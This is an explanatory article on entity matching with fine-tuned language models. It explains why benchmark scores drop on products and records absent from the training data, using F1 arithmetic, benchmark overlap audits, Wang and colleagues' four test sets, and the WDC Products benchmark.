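# How fine-tuned language models handle entities absent from their training data

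## Matching pairs of records with a language model

Entity matching is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same real-world thing. Price trackers use it to group different shops' offers for one product, financial data firms to combine what several sources hold about a company, and bibliographic databases to avoid listing an article twice. Work on the problem goes back more than fifty years (Peeters, Der and Bizer, *WDC Products*, 2023). Early systems used hand-written rules, and from the 2000s most learned from labelled examples instead. Since about 2020, a common approach has been to take a language model trained on a large body of general text and train it further on pairs of records labelled "match" or "non-match". These models do very well on products, papers and companies that appeared in the training pairs, but worse, often much worse, on those that did not.

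### Records, entities and labels

A record is one description of a thing, such as a shop's listing of a product. The entity is the thing itself. Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis (2026), in *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution*, draw the same line in shopping terms: a vendor writes an offer, and many differently worded offers can stand for one catalogue product. Moslemi, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Entity Matching*, state the task formally. Every record $r$ belongs to some entity $g(r)$, but nobody has the mapping $g$. The goal is a function $f$ such that

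$$f(r, r') = 1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad g(r) = g(r').$$

This makes entity matching a case of pairwise classification, in which the input is two items and the output is a single label for the pair, such as "match", rather than a label for each item.

Two pairs of software listings in *Deep Entity Matching with Pre-Trained Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) show why matching records is harder than it sounds.

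| Listing in shop A | Listing in shop B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| instant immersion spanish deluxe 2.0, price 49.99 | instant immers spanish dlux 2, price 36.11 | match |
| adventure workshop 4th-6th grade 7th edition, price 19.99 | encore inc adventure workshop 4th-6th grade 8th edition, price 17.10 | non-match |

The Spanish courses are the same product, even though they share only two exact words and one costs over a quarter less than the other. The workshops have nearly identical titles, but their edition numbers differ, so they are different products. Researchers use the term "corner cases" for matches that look dissimilar and non-matches that look alike, which are common in product data. Karapiperis and colleagues point out that "Jon" and "John" are quite likely the same person, whereas "128GB" and "256GB" are always different products.

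Running a large model on every possible pair would take too much computation, so a faster filter, known as blocking, first removes pairs with little in common, such as those whose titles share no word. When Li and colleagues matched two tables of employers, there were about 49 billion possible pairs after they had removed duplicates, and blocking cut these to under 11 million. The records in the remaining pairs already resemble each other, so much of the matcher's work is distinguishing similar records that refer to different entities.

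### From a pair of records to a score

Most matchers of the early 2020s use BERT or RoBERTa. Both are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, typically 12 or 24, and compute a vector for each word or word fragment that depends on all the other words in the input. "Sharp" therefore gets different vectors in "Sharp TV" and "Sharp resolution". Developers pretrain these models to fill in missing words across a huge collection of ordinary text, which requires no human labels. Fine-tuning then continues training the pretrained model on labelled examples of one task.

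Ditto, which Li and colleagues first released in 2020, is a good historical example because it adds little to the language model. It writes both records as one string, which opens with a summary token and has a separator between the records. One special marker comes before each attribute name (title, manufacturer, price) and another before each value. The transformer encodes both records together, so every layer can relate "dlux" in one to "deluxe" in the other. Its output at the summary token is a vector $h$ of 768 numbers that represents the pair.

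Pretraining provides no way to turn $h$ into a matching decision, so Li and colleagues put a new classification head on top, a single linear layer followed by a softmax:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad s_\theta(r, r') = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}.$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_0$ are the raw values for "match" and "non-match", and $\theta$ stands for all the weights, old and new. The score $s_\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the estimated probability of a match. A threshold $\tau$ turns it into a decision:

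$$\hat{y} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ s_\theta(r, r') \geq \tau, \quad \text{otherwise } \hat{y} = 0.$$

The developer picks $\tau$ using validation data, a set of labelled pairs kept separate from the training and test data. These formulas largely follow the notation in *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Training needs a measure of how wrong a score is. The standard choice for this kind of classifier is cross-entropy loss. With $y = 1$ for a match and $y = 0$ for a non-match,

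$$L = -\,y \log s_\theta - (1-y)\log(1 - s_\theta).$$

If the pair is a match, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, while a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training procedure calculates how each weight in the new head and the transformer layers beneath it affects the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over thousands of labelled pairs.

This formula uses only the score and the label, so a weight change that ties the words "adventure workshop" to the answer "non-match" lowers the loss on that pair, just as one that makes the model compare the edition numbers does. The order of the records can also matter, because the architecture does not force the score for (A, B) to equal the score for (B, A). Li and colleagues therefore randomly swap the two records during training to push the model towards symmetric answers.

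This simple method worked on the tests of its time. Trained on 215,000 pairs from four product categories, Ditto reached an F1 (a measure explained below) of 94.1 out of 100, about four points above the previous best system.

### Cross-encoders, bi-encoders and generative matchers

Ditto is a cross-encoder. It reads both records together and scores the pair with a newly trained classification head. This allows detailed comparison, but the model has to process every candidate pair from scratch.

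A bi-encoder turns each record into a vector separately and then compares the two vectors, often by the cosine of the angle between them. In fine-tuning, the loss pulls the vectors of matching records together and pushes those of non-matching records apart, up to a set margin. The developer can store the vectors and reuse them, which makes bi-encoders fast enough for blocking. However, the model compresses each record without any information about the other one, so a detail such as "7th edition" can get lost.

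A generative matcher reads both records together, as a cross-encoder does, but answers in text, using the language model's existing output layer. Fine-tuning, if there is any, teaches the model to produce "yes" for a match and "no" for a non-match.

Until recently, studies comparing these designs tended to also vary the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by fine-tuning all three designs on one family of open models, Qwen3, across nine datasets. Going from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the bi-encoders' average F1 from 72.5 to 81.5 and the cross-encoders' from 83.0 to 84.1. A bigger model can therefore make up for much, but in these runs not all, of what bi-encoders lose by reading the two records separately.

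Generative models can also match records without fine-tuning. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives a large language model an instruction and the two records, but no labelled examples. Peeters, Steiner and Bizer (2023), in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, asked questions such as "Do the two product descriptions match?", in some versions adding an instruction to answer yes or no. They counted a reply as a match if it contained the word "yes" and as a non-match otherwise. The wording of the question can greatly affect the results. On a hard set of product pairs, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had an F1 of 21 with the question above and 81 when asked whether the descriptions "refer to the same real-world product". A low zero-shot score may therefore reflect a badly chosen question more than an inability to match records.

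### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the matcher's claimed matches that are real. Recall is the share of the real matches that it finds. The test set behind those two scores contains 259 matching and 989 non-matching pairs, and an invented matcher might divide them like this:

| | Output: match | Output: non-match |
|---|---|---|
| Real matches (259) | 207 | 52 |
| Real non-matches (989) | 69 | 920 |

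Precision is 207 / (207 + 69) = 0.75, and recall is 207 / 259 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \cdot 207}{2 \cdot 207 + 69 + 52} \approx 0.774,$$

or 77.4 on the scale of 0 to 100 that is usual in this field.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is much higher at (207 + 920) / 1248, or 90.3%. But in Walmart-Amazon, a widely used product dataset, only 9.4% of the pairs are matches, so a program that always outputs "non-match" scores 90.6% accuracy. Its F1 is 0 because it never finds a match. Researchers in the field prefer F1 because its formula leaves out correct rejections, such as the 920 in the table.

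However, F1 depends on how rare matches are. Suppose the invented matcher is given ten times as many non-matches and makes mistakes on them at the same rate. It raises 690 false alarms instead of 69, so precision drops to 0.23 and F1 to 35.8, although the matcher has not changed. A fall in F1 from one dataset to another therefore does not by itself show that a model has failed to generalise.

### When test pairs differ from training pairs

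Researchers usually test a classifier by splitting the labelled data at random, so the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, with the same mix of products, phrasings and labels. Distribution shift occurs when the training and test pairs come from different distributions. In entity matching, this shift takes several forms, and published comparisons often change more than one at once.

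The test pairs may involve new entities while the kinds of shops, the attributes and the type of product stay the same. The criteria for a match don't change, so a model that had learned to compare records should lose little performance. An entity counts as unseen here if none of its records occurs in any fine-tuning pair. It may still appear in the pretraining data, since many web pages mention products as famous as the PlayStation 5.

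Record formats can change too. A field may be named "price" in one source and "cost" in another, or an address may be split into several fields in one source and kept in a single line in another. In a set of book records that Zhang and colleagues examined, 82% of the matching test pairs had combinations of attributes that did not appear in the training or validation data. A change of domain is a bigger change because it alters which differences matter for deciding whether two records match. A different year may distinguish two models of a car, but a preprint and its journal version may match even if their years differ.

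Finally, the share of matches can differ between training and test data. In the shoe category of Ditto's product data, 9.8% of the pairs in the largest training set were matches, against 27.3% in the test set. Shoes were also the only category where Ditto, given all the training data, scored lower than an older system, DeepMatcher (90.1 against 92.6). Li and colleagues suggest the changed share as a possible cause, but it can't fully explain the result, since DeepMatcher faced the same change.

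Training on one dataset and testing on another, known as cross-dataset transfer, tends to introduce all of these at once. It is a realistic test, but a poor way to isolate the effect of unseen entities.

Shift matters so much because a random split cannot detect when a model relies on a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. The word is also often used for the cue behind such a rule, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns position instead of shape, so it scores well on new pictures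 arranged the same way, but its accuracy falls to chance once the shapes move. A random split could not have exposed this, because the position rule and the shape rule give the same answers in such a test.

In one reported case, a classifier appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible in the image, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

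A matcher can go wrong in a similar way. Li and colleagues warn that if the non-matching companies in the training data always have different phone numbers, the model may learn to reject pairs on the phone number alone. Ditto therefore deletes random stretches of text from the records during training, so that no single clue is always present. Experiments are needed to find out which shortcuts fine-tuned matchers actually take, and tests on familiar entities are poorly suited to this.

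### New entities in everyday use

Unfamiliar entities are routine in practice, which is partly why Peeters and colleagues built WDC Products. New products keep appearing in online shops, and bibliographic databases deal mainly with new books and articles. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the figure for September 2024, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. It received a record 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

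OpenAlex, an open index of more than 240 million scholarly works, adds tens of thousands of works a day. For each incoming record, it first checks whether the work is already in the index, using a DOI (a registered identifier) or other metadata. If no existing work matches, the record may become a new entry. A new paper that first appears as a preprint therefore requires at least two decisions. The preprint's record should match nothing in the index, and the journal version's record, arriving months later, should match the preprint. A model fine-tuned before the paper existed would have to make both decisions without any training pairs that include the paper.

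Fine-tuning again on new labeled pairs helps only until the next batch arrives. *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026) notes that such labels are often unavailable or expensive in companies.

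## How the choice of test pairs hides or reveals the failure

Most matching benchmarks are made by randomly splitting labelled pairs into training, validation and test sets. *A Critical Re-evaluation of Benchmark Datasets for (Deep) Learning-Based Matching Algorithms* (Papadakis, Christen and Kirielle, 2023) examined 13 established datasets, all of which put three fifths of their pairs into training and one fifth each into validation and testing. The same pair almost never appears in two of these sets, but the same record often does, because one record usually belongs to several pairs. For example, a laptop listing might match one offer in another shop and also appear in four non-matching pairs with similar laptops.

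### Why a random split leaves so few new records

Take a record that occurs in five labelled pairs, one of which has ended up in the test set. The record is new to the model only if the other four pairs all missed the training set. Each pair misses it with probability 0.4, so the chance of this is

$$0.4^4 = 0.0256,$$

or about 2.6%. A test pair is completely new only if both of its records are. If the second record also occurs in five pairs, eight other pairs have to miss the training set, and the chance drops to $0.4^8$, or about one test pair in 1,500. More generally, if a share $p$ of the pairs goes to training, a test record that occurs in $k$ pairs is absent from training with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}$.

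DBLP-ACM, a standard benchmark of computer science papers listed in two bibliographic databases, has about five labelled pairs per record, with 12,363 pairs for 2,616 records from one database and 2,294 from the other. The number varies widely between records, though. When a pair lands in the test set, a record with only that pair is always new, while a record with ten pairs is new in about 0.03% of cases.

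Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap between Reality and Ideality of Entity Matching*, measured the overlap between training and test data in ten widely used benchmarks. In eight of them, all the test entities also appeared in the training data, and in the other two 99% did. The overlap in records was 96 to 100% in six benchmarks and 62 to 81% in the other four, which come from a large collection of web shop offers called WDC. A year later, Papadakis and colleagues described this as the only earlier work to question the quality of the field's benchmarks.

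The newer *TRL-Bench* (Pang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures. It counts each distinct test record once and keeps the two sources of each dataset apart. In DBLP-ACM, 87 to 88% of the test records also occurred in training or validation pairs. In Walmart-Amazon, 88% of Walmart's records did, but only 55% of Amazon's. The two audits may have covered different versions of the data, since Wang and colleagues list about 20 non-matches per match for DBLP-ACM and the usual version has fewer than five. Even on the lower count, few test pairs consist of two new records, with only 50 of 2,293 in Amazon-Google, another product benchmark, and 105 of 2,049 in Walmart-Amazon.

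The overlap also grows with the training set. The WDC offers come with four training sets of different sizes and one shared test set of 4,398 pairs. About 22% of the test records also appear in the smallest training set. For the largest, which was used to train Ditto when it reached an F1 of 94.1, the share is between 71 and 75%. So when a matcher's score on this benchmark rises with more training data, some of the gain may come from the larger overlap.

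Overlap gives a model the opportunity to rely on familiar records, but doesn't show that it does so. Papadakis and colleagues tried a simple rule that measures how many words two records share and accepts every pair above a threshold. The rule can't memorise records, yet it reached an F1 of 93.1 on DBLP-ACM, where the best neural matcher got 99.2, so that benchmark is easy even without memorisation. On Walmart-Amazon the same rule reached only 45.3, against 85.0 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. This larger gap could come from the neural model comparing records better or from remembering them.

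### From familiar records to a new dataset

Biologists met this problem earlier with models that also take pairs as input, in their case two proteins, and predict whether they interact. Each protein appears in many pairs. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sorted the test pairs into three classes. In class C1 both proteins occur in the training pairs, in C2 only one does, and in C3 neither does. They tested seven prediction methods, including support vector machines, a random forest and two heuristics, on yeast and human data. Performance differed significantly between the classes regardless of the type of method.

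*Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* tests a method on the same yeast data and reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting one. Guessing gives 0.5. The method scored 0.82 on both randomly chosen test pairs and C1, but 0.62 on C2 and 0.61 on C3, so a single unfamiliar protein, as in C2, removed most of its advantage over guessing. *SPRINT*, which compares five methods on Park and Marcotte's data, also reports nearly identical results for random test pairs and C1, with lower results on C2 and lower still on C3.

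Random test pairs behave like C1 because nearly all of them are C1, more than 99% in Park and Marcotte's experiments. The pairs that biologists might want predictions for look very different. Humans have 21,946 protein-coding genes by the count they used, which makes about 241 million possible pairs. Only 19.2% of these were C1, while 49.2% were C2 and 31.6% were C3. All three percentages follow from the share $q$ of proteins that occur in the known interactions:

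$$\text{C1} = q^2, \qquad \text{C2} = 2q(1-q), \qquad \text{C3} = (1-q)^2.$$

A value of $q = 0.438$ reproduces them. Even with 44% of the proteins covered, four out of five possible pairs contain at least one uncovered protein. Park and Marcotte recommended reporting a separate score for each class. They did not object to random test sets for researchers who only care about C1 pairs, as long as the paper states the limitation.

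Entity matching needs one more distinction, because a record can be new while its entity is not. A shop may write a fresh listing for a phone that already has a dozen listings in the training data. Adding the case where the whole dataset is new gives five kinds of test:

| Test pairs | What a high score shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Both records occur in training pairs | The matcher handles new combinations of familiar records | Whether it compares records or recognises them |
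| One record is familiar, the other new | It can link a new listing to a known catalogue | How much the familiar record helps |
| Both records are new, their entities familiar | It copes with new wording for known products | Whether it works on products without training examples |
| Both records and their entities are new | It can match new things within the same kind of data | Whether this carries over to other sources and formats, and whether pretraining text covered the entities |
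| The whole dataset is new | It can work without labels from the target data | Which of the many changes caused any fall |

The last kind is what a company faces when it wants to use a matcher on its own tables without labelling anything. *A Deep Dive Into Cross Dataset Entity Matching* tests eight matchers this way on 11 datasets. In the cross-dataset tests of Zhang and colleagues, generative matchers kept the largest share of the performance that training on the target dataset would have given, and bi-encoders kept the smallest.

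A cross-dataset test changes many things at once, so isolating the effect of new entities calls for a test within one dataset, which must be built carefully. The obvious method is to divide the entities into groups and keep only the pairs whose records fall in the same group. This keeps every matching pair, since both records belong to the same entity, but it often removes non-matching pairs. If 60% of the entities go to training and 20% each to validation and testing, and the non-matches pair entities at random, only $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 44\%$ of the non-matches remain.

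In *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning protein–protein interaction*, Nogueira-Rodríguez, Glez-Peña and colleagues (2025) split pairs of yeast proteins at random, then deleted every training pair that contained a protein from the held-out part. This removed so many pairs that they had to divide the data into 50 parts and hold out one at a time to keep about as many training pairs as in ordinary three-fold cross-validation.

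Information can leak between training and test sets even when the data is split by entity. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) introduces a benchmark for deciding whether two companies belong to the same corporate family. A company can be a subsidiary in one family and the parent in another, and two families can have the same name once spelling differences are removed. The paper therefore groups all families that share a company or a name, and assigns each whole group to training, validation or testing. It then draws the non-matching pairs within each set, so it doesn't have to discard any.

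An earlier version of that benchmark also had a flaw that splitting the data by entity cannot fix. Its matches included a parent company, while its non-matches were pairs of subsidiaries. Many parents are holding companies with no address in the data, so checking whether both companies had an address separated matches from non-matches almost perfectly. This cue works just as well on companies absent from the training data, as long as the test pairs are built the same way. A model that relies on it could score very well on unseen entities and still be useless on other data.

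### One training set, four test sets

Wang and colleagues wanted to vary the familiarity of the test pairs without changing the training data. They built a corpus of 126,277 listings from a large Chinese shopping site, covering 10,000 products in clothing, shoes and accessories. Each product has 10 to 20 listings, and people checked by hand which listings belong to the same product.

The experiments use only a small part of this corpus. For each of four datasets, one per category and one across all categories, Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 250 products for training and held out another 100. They also held back 40% of the listings of each training product. This allowed them to build four test sets for a single training set:

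- both listings occur in the training data ("vanilla" in the paper);
- one listing occurs in the training data and the other is a held-back listing of a training product ("record linking");
- both are held-back listings of training products ("cluster-focused matching");
- both belong to the 100 held-out products ("open matching").

Every test set had three non-matches per match. They tested Ditto and the older DeepMatcher, which starts from fixed word vectors instead of a pretrained transformer. On the dataset with all categories, the F1 scores were:

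| Test pairs | DeepMatcher | Ditto |
|---|---|---|
| Both records seen | 78.48 | 93.06 |
| One record seen | 70.20 | 88.27 |
| New records of seen products | 65.18 | 84.02 |
| New products | 53.09 | 67.82 |

Ditto lost 25.2 points between the top and bottom rows, and DeepMatcher lost 25.4, so the drop is not specific to pretrained transformers. Pretraining raised scores by about 15 to 19 points at every level of familiarity, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar entities stayed about the same.

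Ditto lost 4.8 points when one record was new, another 4.3 when both were, and then 16.2 more, the largest drop, when the products were new too. Its total loss by category ranged from 19 points for clothing to 30 for accessories, where its score fell from 91.41 to 61.19, a drop that the first score alone would not have revealed.

Wang and colleagues also gave the matchers product photos. A model that used only photos scored 95.42 on familiar listings and 74.14 on new products, while one that combined photos and text scored 96.89 and 78.45. Adding photos to the text raised scores by more than ten points on new products and by under four on familiar listings, which narrowed the gap from 25 points to a still large 18.

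### Adding non-matches

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the number of non-matches in the test sets from 3 to 100 per match. Ditto's F1 on new products fell to 14.52, and DeepMatcher's to 6.98. Most of the extra loss has nothing to do with the entities, even though the scores look like a far worse failure on unseen ones.

As the earlier example with ten times as many non-matches showed, F1 falls even when the matcher stays the same. To work out by how much, let $r$ be the matcher's recall, $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of non-matches that it wrongly accepts) and $n$ the number of non-matches per match. For every real match in the test set, the matcher finds $r$ matches on average, misses $1 - r$ and raises $nf$ false alarms. Putting these into the definition of F1 gives

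$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + nf}.$$

The matcher determines $r$ and $f$, but the person who builds the test chooses $n$. Suppose a matcher has 95% recall and wrongly accepts 3% of non-matches. On 100 matches and 300 non-matches, it finds 95 matches and raises 9 false alarms, for an F1 of 93.1. On 100 matches and 10,000 non-matches, it finds the same 95 matches but raises 300 false alarms, and its F1 falls to 38.4.

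Those two invented scores are very close to what Ditto got on familiar listings, 93.06 and 38.52. In fact, since there are two measured F1 scores for each kind of test pair, the formula can be solved for the recall and false-positive rate behind them. This assumes that the same trained model took both tests and that the added non-matches were about as hard as the original ones. The notes published with the data, ember's *Constructed Benchmarks*, fit the assumption, as they list one training set and eight test sets for each category. The results for Ditto are:

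| Test pairs | F1 with 100 non-matches per match | Implied recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both records seen | 38.52 | 95% | 3.0% |
| One record seen | 32.71 | 87% | 3.5% |
| New records of seen products | 28.55 | 81% | 3.9% |
| New products | 14.52 | 62% | 6.9% |

With new products, Ditto missed 38% of the matches instead of 5% and raised false alarms more than twice as often. The extra non-matches didn't change the matcher, but they gave its false alarms more weight in the F1 score, which fell by 54.5 points even on listings it had trained on. Unseen entities therefore explain only part of the drop in F1 from 93.06 to 14.52.

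The number of non-matches per match also affects which kind of mistake lowers F1 more. With 3 non-matches per match, missed matches account for most of Ditto's drop in F1 on new products. If its false-positive rate had stayed at 3.0% and only its recall had dropped, its F1 would have fallen to 72.5. With 100 non-matches per match, false positives lower F1 more. A rise in the false-positive rate to 6.9% would have brought F1 down to about 21 even with no loss of recall.

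A ratio of 100 non-matches to 1 match is within the range Papadakis and colleagues found when they ran a modern blocking method on eight pairs of sources, tuned to keep roughly 90% of the real matches. For Walmart and Amazon, this left about 56 non-matches per match, against fewer than 10 in the standard benchmark. For two databases of films and television, it left more than 300. But in DBLP-ACM, over 95% of the remaining pairs were matches. Looser blocking also tends to add non-matches that are easy to reject, so the false-positive rate would probably fall somewhat as the number of non-matches grows. In that case, the formula's assumption of a constant rate is pessimistic.

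Wang and colleagues also changed the ratio in the training data along with the test data, but that didn't solve the problem. They suspect that training on so few matches makes learning itself harder.

The same arithmetic can also hide a failure. Pang and colleagues retested their models only on pairs in which both records were absent from training and validation. These models turn records into fixed vectors, and only a small classifier on top learns from the labelled pairs. On Amazon-Google, the filter left just 50 pairs, and 74% of them were matches, compared with about 10% in the full test set. The F1 of a text model called GTE rose from 31.0 to 70.0, but answering "match" every time would score 85.1 on those pairs. On the smallest WDC dataset, the filter left 2,718 pairs, of which 26.9% were matches. GTE lost 2.5 points on that dataset, and a table model called TransTab lost 13.9.

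Pang and colleagues ran this check to see whether the overlap distorts the ranking of models, and the ranking barely changed. This result is useful for choosing between models but gives little evidence of how well any of them will do on new records.

### What the scores say about learning

Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks change the task into learning "effective representations of seen clusters/records", where a cluster is the set of all records of one entity. With only 250 training products, the model could learn to recognise each one by its typical words and answer "match" whenever both listings look like the same one of the 250. This would still work on most new listings of those products, but it would fail on the 100 new products. Ditto's scores fit this pattern, with 9 points lost on new listings and a further 16 on new products.

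One would also expect them from a model that does compare the two records but has learned from 250 products which differences to look for. Suppose one shoe brand in the training data includes the colour in its model numbers and another doesn't. A matcher that has learned this will do well on new listings from both brands and may make mistakes on a third brand's, without having memorised any single shoe. Wang and colleagues' four test sets can't distinguish this kind of learning from memorising individual products.

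A misplaced threshold for new products is a less plausible explanation, because the implied rates of both kinds of error went up. If the threshold were the problem, for example because all pairs of new products got lower scores, Ditto would have missed more matches but raised fewer false alarms. Moving the threshold therefore could not have restored the old performance.

The 100 held-out products may also have been harder to tell apart by chance. Random sampling makes a big difference in difficulty unlikely, and the fall appears in all three categories and with both matchers. Still, Wang and colleagues don't report a score for a simple shared-word rule on all four test sets, which would have helped because such a rule treats old and new products alike.

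Both models learned something that carries over to new products, so the strongest version of the claim, that they learned only the training products, is wrong. With three non-matches per match, answering "match" every time gives an F1 of 40. On new products, DeepMatcher scored 53.09 and Ditto scored considerably higher, at 67.82. Finding out how much of the rest is memory takes experiments that test it directly, such as hiding one record of each pair and checking whether the model can still guess the label.

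Fine-tuned models can also score higher than 67.82. Zhang and colleagues used two versions of WDC Products, a benchmark that can vary the share of unseen entities, and chose the test sets in which every entity is new. On the easier version, Ditto averaged 76.4 and a cross-encoder built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 88.7. On the harder version, where 80% of the products are corner cases, Ditto averaged 57.9, with wide variation between training runs, and the Qwen3 model reached 83.2. The Qwen3 model is clearly better at matching new products. But without its scores on familiar products from the same benchmark, we can't tell whether the gap between familiar and new products has closed or scores on both have risen again, as they did between DeepMatcher and Ditto.

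## A benchmark that varies the share of unseen entities

WDC Products has test sets in which none, half or all of the products are absent from the training data. A researcher can train a matcher once, run it on all three and see how much its performance drops on unfamiliar products. Peeters and colleagues at the University of Mannheim released the benchmark in 2023. Three years earlier, the same group had found in a smaller experiment that the drop can be large.

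### An earlier test with 30 new products

In 2020, Peeters, Primpeli and colleagues, in *Using schema.org Annotations for Training and Maintaining Product Matchers*, took 150 computer products from an existing test set and picked 30 of them at random to serve as new ones. They removed every pair containing one of the 30 from the training data, which left about 51,000 pairs, and trained three matchers on these. The F1 scores were:

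| Matcher | Products in the training data | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Word co-occurrence | 83.3 | 42.9 |
| Magellan | 68.4 | 64.2 |
| DeepMatcher | 91.9 | 75.9 |

The two simpler matchers are useful here because what they can learn is clear. The word co-occurrence matcher checks which words appear in both records and learns a weight for each word. If a part number often appears in both records of matching pairs, it gets a high weight. A new product's part number usually has no weight, because the matcher's vocabulary comes from the training data. On new products this matcher found only 30.5% of the matches, down from 81.7%.

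Magellan computes similarity scores for each attribute, such as how many words two titles share, and trains a classifier to combine them. It learns nothing about individual words. A similarity score means much the same for a new product as for one in the training data, so Magellan lost only 4 points, compared with 16 for the neural system DeepMatcher, though Magellan also started from a much lower score.

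More training on 3,826 pairs about the new products raised DeepMatcher's score on those products to around 90, but its score on the old products fell to about 89. Training on the old and new pairs together prevented this drop but took roughly 30 times as much computing time per pass through the data.

The experiment was small, with only 59 matching pairs of new products. It also made familiar products too easy to match because, as the previous section described, most test records in this data also occur in the largest training set. DeepMatcher's 16-point difference therefore combines the effect of new records with that of new products. WDC Products allows the two effects to be measured separately.

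### How the benchmark is built

Many online shops label the parts of their product pages with schema.org, a shared vocabulary that search engines can read. The labels often include a product identifier, such as a manufacturer's part number. Peeters and colleagues started from about 98 million labelled offers that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had collected from 603,000 websites in 2020. They treated offers with the same identifier as offers for the same product, so nobody had to label pairs by hand.

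They then removed duplicates, offers that were not in English, offers with very short titles, and offers whose wording did not fit the others for the same product. The finished benchmark uses 11,715 offers for 2,162 products from 3,259 shops. Two annotators checked 600 of the test pairs and judged about 4% of the labels wrong, so even a perfect matcher would score somewhat below 100.

To control the difficulty, Peeters and colleagues grouped products with similar wording, such as hard drives from one vendor, and drew sets of 500 products from these groups. In a set with 80% corner cases, 400 of the products have at least four very similar but different products in the same set, and the other 100 were chosen at random. They built sets with 50% and 20% corner cases in the same way. They switched at random between several similarity measures when searching for similar products, because a benchmark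 built with only one might be easy for any matcher that used the same measure.

Each product that a model trains on has 7 to 15 offers. Two go into the test set, two into the validation set and the other 3 to 11 into the training set. No offer appears in more than one set, so a test on familiar products still uses new offers. For the tests on unseen products, Peeters and colleagues drew a second set of 500 products with two offers each and replaced half or all of the familiar products with these.

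The benchmark also has three training sizes. The small set has two offers per product and 2,500 pairs, the medium set has three offers per product and 6,000 pairs, and the large set has all the training offers and 19,000 to 20,000 pairs. Combining three levels of corner cases, three shares of unseen products and three training sizes gives 27 variants. Every test set contains 500 matches and 4,000 non-matches, so changes in the ratio of matches to non-matches can't distort F1. Always answering "match" would give an F1 of 20.

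### What new products cost each system

Peeters and colleagues trained six systems three times on each training set and averaged the results. Besides word co-occurrence, Magellan and Ditto, they included a plain fine-tuned RoBERTa and two more elaborate neural systems. HierGAT adds a network on top of the language model that combines information from words into attributes and from attributes into whole records. R-SupCon first trains on which offers belong to the same product and only then on pairs. With 50% corner cases and the medium training set, the F1 scores were:

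| System | No unseen products | Half unseen | All unseen | Change from none to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word co-occurrence | 58.07 | 46.04 | 29.70 | −28.4 |
| Magellan | 35.83 | 37.45 | 36.61 | +0.8 |
| RoBERTa | 78.58 | 75.91 | 71.14 | −7.4 |
| Ditto | 79.16 | 75.22 | 70.24 | −8.9 |
| HierGAT | 75.17 | 73.30 | 68.74 | −6.4 |
| R-SupCon | 81.88 | 68.69 | 57.23 | −24.7 |

Word co-occurrence again lost the most on new products and Magellan lost nothing, as expected from what each can learn. Among the four neural systems, HierGAT lost the least and R-SupCon by far the most. In all nine combinations of corner cases and training size, R-SupCon had the highest score of any system on familiar products but the lowest of the neural systems on new ones.

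Plain RoBERTa did slightly better than Ditto on new products in eight of the nine combinations, so these results show no sign that Ditto's random deletion of text during training helped with new products.

The three cross-encoders (RoBERTa, Ditto and HierGAT) lost points mainly because they accepted more non-matches. The published precision and recall imply that Ditto wrongly accepted about 131 of the 4,000 non-matches (3.3%) when the products were familiar and about 269 (6.7%) when they were new. It found 83% of the matches both times. The rise in its false-positive rate is close to the one implied by Wang and colleagues' results for the same step, but in their results Ditto also missed many more matches.

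These models are all small by current standards. With 80% corner cases, RoBERTa scored at most 70.1 on new products, 13 points below the Qwen3 cross-encoder from the previous section.

### Why R-SupCon loses so much

In its first training stage, R-SupCon turns each offer into a vector separately, as a bi-encoder does. It works on batches of 1,024 offers at a time. For an offer $i$, let $P(i)$ be the other offers in the batch for the same product. The standard form of the supervised contrastive loss is

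$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{\,v_i \cdot v_p / t}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{\,v_i \cdot v_a / t}}.$$

The vectors $v$ have length 1, so $v_i \cdot v_p$ is the cosine similarity of two offers. The constant $t$ controls how much weight the loss gives to the most similar offers for other products. The loss falls when offers for the same product move closer together and the other offers in the batch move further away. After 200 passes through the data, the offers for each training product should form a tight cluster. In the second stage, the language model stays frozen, and only a classification head is trained to decide from the vectors whether two offers match.

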